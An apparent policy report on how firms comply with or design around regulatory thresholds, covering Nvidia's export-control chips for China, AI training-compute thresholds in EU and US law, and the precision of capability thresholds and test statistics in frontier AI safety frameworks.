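Chip B is the kind of design that got around the 2022 limits. Chip D avoids both rules. It has the same processing score as chip C but uses 60 per cent more silicon, so its density is lower. The density test makes this workaround more expensive but does not prevent it, and the speed at which chip D moves data does not count under the 2023 limits.

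The bureau also added a test that requires judgement. Chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres, such as gaming chips, needed only a notification, and only if they scored 4,800 or more. Thea Kendler, a Commerce Department official, said in remarks published by WTTL that the bureau generally expected manufacturers to know which kind they had made. According to CSET, officials would look at features such as high-bandwidth sockets and at the maker's advertising. A company can change its advertising much more easily than its chip, so the test would be weak without the 4,800 limit.

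### The H20 and the catch-all power

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia developed another chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. The H20 was less powerful than Nvidia's best chips, but like chip D, it had fast connections, which the 2023 limits did not restrict.

Fast memory is particularly useful for running a finished model. To produce each small piece of an answer, a chip may have to read the whole model from memory. If the model takes up 80 gigabytes and the chip reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, it can produce 50 pieces a second. A chip with twice the processing power but half the memory speed could produce only 25. Processing power matters more when the chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the model for all of them.

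On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's regulatory filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that Chinese customers might use the chips in a supercomputer. The Commerce Department also restricted the MI308, a chip made by Nvidia's competitor AMD (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The speed of a chip's connections was again a reason to restrict it, about 18 months after the bureau had dropped the transfer limit.

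American export law allows officials to impose a licence requirement by informing a company individually, usually in a letter. They can use this power to restrict products that the published limits don't cover, without rewriting those limits first. This is quicker than Britain's anti-abuse rule for tax, which requires an opinion from an outside panel, but it gives the company less warning.

Nvidia at first expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) put the charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments at $4.5 billion, and reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended that month. The new requirement did not penalise earlier sales. If half of the H20 revenue was profit, two such quarters would have covered the charge, so the risk of receiving a letter may not deter a company from designing another chip for the Chinese market.

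Defining the restricted chips by comparison with the H20 also sets a new threshold. A company that knows the H20's specifications could try to make a chip slightly slower in both respects. The phrase about combinations makes this riskier, because it isn't clear how much slower the chip would have to be.

### Selling the H200

The government soon became more willing to allow chip sales to China. By late July 2025 it had signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if it paid the government a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

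The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this policy into effect in January. Officials now consider export applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip must be below both limits to qualify for this review, and the exporter may still be refused a licence, whereas under the 2022 rule a chip was exempt from the controls if it was below either of two limits.

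Several of the conditions would also hinder a company that designed a chip specially for China. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so a company that sells none at home can send none to China. The exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, whereas in 2022 the bureau relied on the maker's brochure.

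The bureau justified its conditions as a way to protect American security and chip supplies, and did not present them mainly as a defence against gaming. The conditions also apply only to chips that need a licence, so a company could still try to design a chip that doesn't need one.

By late 2026, sales faced Chinese as well as American restrictions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but that China was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she didn't give a reason.

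### Compliance or avoidance?

American officials evidently thought that chips designed to fit the 2022 limits defeated the limits' purpose. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2023 changes, it said it had designed the density threshold to "preempt future workarounds". On this view, slowing a chip's connections to meet the limits was much like paying a banker in wine to avoid tax.

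Nvidia also has a good case. A published limit defines what companies may sell as well as what they may not. The bureau had called its 2022 approach "calibrated" and said it did not want to interfere unduly with trade, so it presumably expected some sales of chips below the limits. Nvidia's chips did have slower connections, and the company had not hidden anything from officials the way Lehman hid its repurchase agreements from investors.

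The officials' view is more convincing for the 2022 limits, because officials wanted to restrict China's ability to train advanced AI and the permitted chips preserved most of that ability. It is harder to say that the H20 defeated the government's purpose, because Nvidia had given up a good deal of processing power to comply, and nine months after restricting the H20, the government opened the way to sales of a stronger chip. By then officials were trying to balance several aims, including American sales and a technological lead over China, and the policy's changing purpose made its spirit hard for a company to follow.

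### What made the limits easy to design around

Nvidia could design chips to exact, public limits. Secret or vague limits would have made this harder, but they would also have made it risky to develop any chip for export. Companies had pressed for clarity in their comments on the 2022 rule, objecting to wording that covered any other product with similar performance. The bureau replaced that wording with nine named categories. Kendler said that an advisory committee had also helped the bureau define total processing performance more precisely. Officials need such technical help, but the people best able to give it may also be the best at finding gaps in the rules.

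The transfer rate was also convenient to change, because Nvidia could reduce it without giving up the processing power that customers wanted. The 2023 measures were better in this respect, since a designer had to give up processing power or use more silicon. But any measure of a chip will leave out something useful, and for the H20 that was the speed of its connections.

The Chinese market was large enough to justify designing chips to fit the limits. H20 sales made up about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products, or 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue. The company may now have less reason to design for the limits. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, report that its board has set up a committee to oversee export compliance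 directly. One Chinese analyst told them that this could lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than the law requires.

Chinese companies that design their own chips could instead misreport a chip's specifications. They may need a foreign factory such as Taiwan's TSMC to make the chips, and CSET points out that these factories can't screen a design file for its processing score or density, so they mainly rely on what the customer tells them. The 2023 rule therefore directed factories to investigate designs with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. Officials later presumed that certain advanced chips needed a licence unless the evidence showed otherwise, which gives the customer a reason to supply reliable figures.

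The bureau took a year to replace the transfer limit, although American law lets it change export rules without consulting the public first. The delay mattered because the bureau could not get back the chips that Nvidia had already sold, whereas a tax authority that defeats an avoidance scheme can collect the missing tax years later. In 2023, CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on their stockpiles of imported chips.

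The bureau took longer still to deal with rented computing. A company in China doesn't have to import a chip if it can use one over the internet in another country's data centre. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed this out, and in 2023 the bureau replied that it was concerned too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the control the bureau eventually created, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips used to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule sets no exact figure for them to stay below, but their lawyers may end up supplying one, as accountants did for "the major part" of an aircraft's life.

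## Do AI developers keep training runs below compute thresholds?

Nvidia kept chips below the export limits by reducing one of their specifications. An AI developer can stay below a compute threshold more simply, by training a smaller model or stopping training early. But developers also limit compute for reasons unrelated to the law, so a training run that ends below a threshold is by itself weak evidence that the developer was avoiding the threshold.

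### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the extra duties, which include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it with adequate cybersecurity. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

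The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act had taken effect a few days earlier, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that they did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

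California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and adds a revenue test. A developer above the threshold has to publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test would be hard to game, since few companies would give up revenue to avoid writing a safety framework. Because affiliates count, a large company also can't avoid the test by moving its models into a small subsidiary. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

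### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training computation from the size of the model and the amount of data. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in fragments called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the total *C* is therefore roughly:

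*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. The model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked this formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

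In the other, hardware-based method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 60 days at 40 per cent of that speed, the total is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the 23 models that Erben and colleagues compared. Suppose one method gives 9 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.26 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would require the developer to report both and use their geometric mean, which is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ and just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission instead lets the developer choose a method, provided it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The threshold is precise, but a developer close to it has some room to argue about which side it is on.

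The Commission expects developers to estimate their computation before the main training run, known as pre-training, and then to keep tracking the total. Any computation the same developer later uses to improve the model counts towards that total. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training therefore has only 10²⁴ left before it reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the computation for its R1 model on training after pre-training. A developer with the same split would have to keep pre-training below 8 × 10²⁴ to stay under the threshold.

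The guidelines also cover several kinds of computation besides the training of the model itself:

| Computation | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own later training | Yes |
| Generating private training data with AI, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that the public can access | No |
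| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers during training | No |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

Some of these choices remove bad incentives. Safety tests don't count, because if they did, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to test less. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it could not have found the best ten without the others.

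A narrow definition of training compute could leave out most of the computation, as an example from Erben and colleagues shows. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to work out each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a total that covered only the learning would omit over 99 per cent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves were useful for training only in combination with that particular version of the program.

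They were more lenient about combining models, and would count only the largest when a developer built one large model out of several existing ones. They conceded that this might let developers hide computation, but saw no evidence that it would become common. Under their approach, a model built from five others of 4 × 10²⁴ each would stay below the EU line. The Commission chose to count every component model, which would bring the total to 2 × 10²⁵ and put the combined model over the line.

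### Gaining ability without adding to the total

Developers can make a model more capable in several ways without adding much to its compute total, even when that total is counted carefully. One is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a large "teacher". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes an early example in an article with writers from Google DeepMind. The student kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the computation used to train the teacher.

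Suppose a teacher model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a student model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and producing the teacher's predictions for those tokens takes another 4 × 10²⁴. Even if the predictions count, the student's total is 5.2 × 10²⁴, about half the EU threshold. If the teacher's training counted as well, the total would be 2.9 × 10²⁵.

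The teacher is above the threshold, so its developer has to comply with the extra duties if it puts the teacher on the market. The developer might try to avoid these duties by releasing only the student. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for a process essential to a product for others. It seems debatable whether training a student is such a process.

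The Commission does not count the computation used to generate publicly available training data, because AI-generated text that anyone can download may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer that spent 9 × 10²⁴ operations on training and 2 × 10²⁴ on generating private data could therefore reduce its total from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴ by publishing the data. Competitors could then use the data too, which would probably deter most developers.

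Other computation counts in full but improves a model unusually much for the amount used. OpenAI gave o1 extra training in working through problems step by step. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer about each question, which adds nothing to the EU total because the total covers only computation done before release. Giving a finished model tools such as a web browser also adds nothing to the total.

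A company can also build on another company's model. According to the Commission's FAQ, it takes on a model developer's duties only if its modifications use more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company can use up to 10²⁵ on modifications without taking on those duties. The Commission deliberately set this limit high to spare businesses that adapt models for ordinary uses, so a company that stays within it isn't necessarily defeating the law's purpose.

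Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of training computation gives developers an incentive to design models that satisfy it technically while getting around its spirit. They imagine a developer that plans a model around a technique that doesn't count towards the total, expecting to avoid the duties for systemic risk. But they use the example mainly to show that a sudden change in the definition would upset the developer's plans. Such a developer would probably regard its design as ordinary planning.

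### Who would gain from staying below?

How much a developer gives up by staying below a compute threshold depends on how far above it the developer would otherwise have gone. Erben and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If growth is 4.5-fold a year, a developer that cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵ would be set back about two months. A developer that had planned a run of 10²⁶ would be set back about a year and a half.

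Leading developers are unlikely to keep training runs below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to avoid regulation. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 46 times that much compute. Smaller companies whose models would slightly exceed the threshold have the most to gain from staying below it. Shortening a run by a fifth might cost them less than the testing, reporting and security that the EU's AI Act requires. Small developers have much less reason to stay below California's threshold of 10²⁶, because the state's revenue test exempts them from publishing a framework even if they exceed it.

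### The evidence for avoidance

No clear case has come to light of a developer keeping a training run below a threshold for legal reasons, but there is some evidence that people have considered it. humanxai (2026), a little-known blog, advises companies that adapt existing models to set a hard limit on computation below the regulatory threshold, though this is not evidence that any company has done so. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also note that regulation could make releasing models above a threshold less attractive.

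Data on actual models don't establish whether developers keep training runs below compute thresholds. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated had used at least 10²⁵ operations. Six of them had estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, so there was no obvious gap just above the threshold. But the list leaves out models below the threshold, so it can't show whether unusually many were just under it. Most of the 33 also came out before the EU duties began.

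The estimates are also too rough to reveal bunching. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 as high-precision, and it judged that another 22 models were probably below the line but might have been above it. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI often estimates computation from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose computation it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model that used 8 × 10²⁴ could be estimated at anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, so a cluster of models just below the line would be spread across both sides of it.

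Some models fall a little below the threshold, but usually for innocent reasons. Meta trained the middle-sized version of Llama 3 with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but it also trained a larger version with 3.8 × 10²⁵, so it was evidently not trying to keep the whole family below the EU's threshold. Developers often offer several sizes because small models are cheaper to run, and one of them may happen to fall near a threshold.

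GPT-5 looks more suspicious at first. OpenAI had always used far more computation for each new generation of GPT, but it probably trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the EU duties began. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the earlier trend, a hundred times the EU threshold.

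The commercial explanation is much better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that new methods of training models to reason let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI was also short of time because competitors were doing well, and it lacked the computation and data to try the new methods on a larger model quickly. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI does not list regulation among the reasons, although it was working from public information and had not seen OpenAI's plans.

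Better training methods could easily produce the same pattern as avoidance. If a developer once needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain level of performance and now needs a tenth of that, its next model may fall below the EU threshold without anyone considering the law. The threshold would then miss a capable model. The merger thresholds similarly missed many acquisitions because they didn't count intangible assets, even when companies had done nothing to avoid the thresholds.

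The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Commission has been able to impose fines for only about four months. Before August 2026, a developer that wanted to avoid the duties could have delayed complying instead of keeping its training runs below the threshold. Training runs planned since then may not have produced a public model yet.

Checking would be difficult even with the Commission's powers to demand information. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers declare, but a developer with a new method would look the same as one that had left some computation out of its total. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and comparing the two ways of estimating computation. These measures would help against false totals, but a developer that really did stop at 9.5 × 10²⁴ would pass every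 check, and only its internal plans could show why it stopped there.

### How many models will cross the lines?

If the number of models near a threshold grows, more developers will have a reason to consider staying below it, and researchers will have a better chance of noticing if they do. In 2025 several groups forecast how many models would cross each threshold. The Epoch AI figures below come from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which counts only notable models and excludes later versions built on the same pre-training run.

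| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10²⁵ | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | Over 200 (61 to 528) |

The first range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10²⁵ in mid-2025 was close to the bottom of the range. In April 2026 the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, which is still far short of thousands. For 10²⁶, only two models on the mid-2025 list had a numerical estimate above the threshold, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. No comparable public count for 2026 has turned up, so it is too early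 to judge Epoch AI's forecast of 30.

Companies near the EU threshold may also hope that it will be raised. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶, because the present threshold would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. MLex reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. When Bertuzzi wrote in April, the Commission had not committed to a change. A developer that expects an increase has less reason to redesign a model to stay below 10²⁵, since the model it wants to train might soon be below the threshold anyway.

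## How precise are the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks?

A developer can estimate how much computation it used to train a model, but nobody can add up dangerous ability in the same way, so a capability threshold needs more parts than a compute threshold. Someone has to describe the ability, choose a test as a proxy for it, interpret the results and apply a safeguard if the model has crossed the threshold. A threshold can be precise at one of these steps and vague at another.

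### From a description to a safeguard

A typical example is the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with people who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because the threshold would otherwise rise as each new model became ordinary. But readers could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful". If 5 per cent of novices could complete some step with the tools of 2021 and 8 per cent could do so with the model, one reader might call the difference trivial and another might call it a 60 per cent increase.

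OpenAI can't ask novices to build a weapon, so it relies mainly on automated tests, which cover five stages from the first idea to the weapon's release. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High level. This step is the closest to a precise rule, such as a speed limit, but the framework doesn't list the scores.

A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than relying on the score alone. It can also ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. The company's leadership can reject its recommendation.

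The same group judges whether the safeguards for a High model reduce the risk enough for release. The company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then say publicly that it is relaxing them, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

OpenAI's threshold combines one fixed number with open-ended judgements, whereas the old 90 per cent test for leases did not allow a committee to weigh the rest of the evidence.

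### Current wording at five developers

The other leading developers revised their frameworks in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from the end of June, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July. OpenAI has added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe.

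| Developer | Example of the wording | Rule or standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Standard |
| Anthropic | AI that can replace all its researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5" | Standard containing a number |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Standard with a fixed baseline |
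| Google DeepMind | "Explicit determinations of risk acceptability" | Standard |
| xAI | "Appropriate safety margins" | Standard |
| Meta | AI that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe | Standard |
| Meta | Below 75 per cent on simple hacking challenges | Rule, but only for a first screening |

Google DeepMind organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of these levels and that it makes "holistic assessments" of the risk. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new levels as an improvement but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

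Vague wording can also leave gaps. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that removes bottlenecks by "automating" attacks or the discovery of useful vulnerabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls this "pretty vague" and points out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything. A strict reader could place such a model below the threshold.

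Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has more numbers, but they depend on estimates. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double the normal rate. Suppose Anthropic estimates that the effective scale of models, which combines computation with better methods, normally grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold, so 60-fold growth would not be enough. If Anthropic instead estimated the normal rate at sevenfold, the requirement would be 49-fold, and 60-fold growth would be enough. The company must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase and likely that progress will accelerate further.

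Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Three of its four revisions between April and July 2026 changed the wording of a threshold. In the latest one, Anthropic explains that AI tools don't trigger the threshold if they only make up for a slowdown from other causes. The clarification is reasonable, but it shows that a definition with several numbers can still leave a lot unsettled.

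### The most precise limits

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set numbers for the testing itself. According to the change log in the current version, testers were to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer. The buffer meant, roughly, that if Anthropic expected a danger to appear in a model of a certain scale, its tests had to give warning at a sixth of that scale.

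Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of testing was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required its staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Accounting regulators made much the same trade when they replaced percentages with "the major part". The new wording can still apply as the science changes, but outsiders can no longer check whether Anthropic kept the promised distance.

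xAI wrote something closer to a pure rule. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the condition for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK. This is a published test that asks a model a question neutrally, puts it under pressure to lie, and compares the answers. Strictly speaking, the limit concerned the model's behaviour and not its abilities. xAI also required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

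The MASK limit was easy to understand and fairly easy for outsiders to check, but not very demanding, since a model that lied 49 times out of 100 would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version with the same limit, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In Diver's terms, the limit was transparent and accessible but not congruent. It also left out an important condition, which was whether testers should leave in place xAI's standing instructions telling its models not to deceive users.

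Both numbers were gone by June 2026. xAI now decides whether risks are acceptable by an "overall judgment" and adds "appropriate safety margins". The sentence in which xAI promises these margins appears word for word in OpenAI's second framework. That sentence refers to "risk tiers", which OpenAI describes in several tables but xAI doesn't describe.

xAI didn't explain the change in the new document. But under California's Senate Bill 53, a missed number could now be a breach of the law as well as an embarrassment. That gives every developer covered by the law a reason to prefer words to numbers, whatever xAI's own reason was.

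Meta has moved in the other direction, and its framework now contains the most numbers of the five. Its cybersecurity assessment begins with simple challenges, in which a model must break into a single poorly defended target. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta treats the risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and holds back its release until harder tests are complete.

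The score counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75 per cent when *p* is only about 13 per cent. Meta's limit is therefore much stricter than it looks, and a developer that kept the 75 per cent figure but allowed only one attempt would have a far weaker rule.

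Meta's other numbers are less firm. It gives "at least 40% on MASK" as an illustrative requirement for models that can do two-hour programming tasks, but doesn't say what the 40 per cent measures. If it is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, Meta would accept more lying than xAI did. For biological weapons, Meta's example requires a model to respond safely to at least 80 per cent of the questions in one test, and to 40 per cent when users try to trick it. These figures aren't comparable with xAI's old limit of one answer in 20, because the companies used different questions.

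A precise trigger also achieves little if the consequence is vague. In its 2026 revision, Meta made the trigger more sensitive by counting a model as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, where previously the model had to "uniquely enable" one. But Meta also changed the consequence of a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and that of a critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

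### Where the developer can choose

Developers need some freedom to change their tests, because questions leak into training data and researchers find errors in the answers. Meta says it has no fixed set of tests. But developers could also use this freedom to replace a test that gives inconvenient results. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". If xAI's old limit still applied, somebody would have to decide whether a score on the revised test satisfied it.

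Elicitation is harder to specify than the test. A requirement to use 1 per cent of compute is easy to verify, but a developer could use all of it badly. Anthropic replaced this requirement in 2024 with a duty to match the efforts attackers would make, which fits the purpose better but requires a guess about the attackers. OpenAI promises to use the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Meta lets the model keep working until its performance levels off or it runs out of room for text, and has people check the records for failures that would be easy to fix. These instructions are useful, and an outside tester could check whether staff had followed them.

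Safety margins also depend on judgement now that the sixfold buffer has gone. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that it was. That is a generous margin, but OpenAI describes it as a precaution it has taken rather than a requirement. The company first wrote that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in a model, and later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level.

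Deadlines can look more precise than they are. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines this, not when the model acquires the ability, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year, which is easy to check but leaves time for several new models between assessments. It may run smaller tests when it updates a model, but hasn't committed to doing so every time.

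The developer must also decide what counts as a new model. Suppose it releases four updates, each 10 per cent better than the last on some measure. None looks like a significant change, but together they make the model 46 per cent better. Meta partly prevents this by comparing the computation used for an update with the total used for the last version it reported on, rather than for the previous update. But the increase must be "substantial", and smaller modifications inherit the old risk rating. OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. That wording is harder to get around with small steps, although the Safety Advisory Group decides the doubtful cases.

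### Chance and the 20 per cent line

Even a developer with a fixed test and a fixed line has to deal with luck. Suppose it must add safeguards if a model completes at least 20 per cent of 50 hacking tasks. The model's true success rate is 24 per cent, meaning that it would complete that share of an endless supply of similar tasks. It will complete 12 of the 50 on average, but it will fall below the line if it happens to complete nine or fewer. The probability of this is:

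P(*X* ≤ 9) = Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.24ᵏ × 0.76⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.21, summing from *k* = 0 to 9

The safeguards therefore aren't applied to the model about one time in five. If the developer runs the test three times, the chance that at least one result falls below the line is 1 − 0.793³, or about one half. The developer could pick that result without being dishonest, because its staff might notice a software fault in the two high-scoring runs and never look for one in the low-scoring run.

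This calculation assumes that each run uses fresh tasks. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks and always fails the other 38, repeating the test will give 24 per cent every time.

A safety margin makes it less likely that a dangerous model goes undetected. If the developer acts at 14 per cent instead of 20, it will miss the model with a true rate of 24 per cent only about 3 per cent of the time, but it will also flag many weaker models. The table compares several ways of deciding whether to act, using that model and another with a true rate of 12 per cent.

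| How the developer decides | Chance of missing the 24% model | Chance of flagging the 12% model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 50 tasks, line at 20% | 21% | 7% |
| Lowest of three such runs | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| One run of 50 tasks, acting at 14% | 3% | 39% |
| One run of 50 tasks, flagged unless the whole 95% interval is below 20% | 0.3% | 73% |
| One run of 500 tasks, line at 20% | Under 2% | Almost zero |
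| One run of 500 tasks, flagged unless the whole 95% interval is below 20% | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |

The confidence intervals in the table show the range of true rates that fit each result reasonably well. If the model completes nine of 50 tasks, its measured rate is 18 per cent, but a standard formula gives an interval from about 10 to 31 per cent, so the result is weak evidence that the model is below the 20 per cent line. For the whole interval to be below 20 per cent, the model could complete at most four of 50 tasks (8 per cent), or about 82 of 500 (16 per cent). A rule that required this would give a developer with a safe model a reason to run a longer test.

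A regulator that writes confidence intervals into a threshold should make the developer show that the model is below the threshold, rather than wait for proof that it is above. If the developer had to act only when the whole interval was above 20 per cent, a model tested on 50 tasks would have to complete at least 16 before safeguards were required. A model with a true rate of 24 per cent would do that only about one time in eight, so the developer could avoid safeguards by keeping its tests short.

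Pre-registration would make it harder for a developer to choose the run that suits it. Before testing, the developer would give an outsider a plan stating the tasks, the number of runs, the elicitation method and how it will combine the results. If it had committed to averaging three runs of 50 fresh tasks, it would fail to flag the model about one time in ten, compared with half the time if it could choose the lowest result. It could still discard a faulty run, but it would have to explain why. OpenAI's indicative thresholds partly do this, because the company sets them before it sees the results. They would constrain the company more if it gave them to an outsider and had to justify any decision that went against them.

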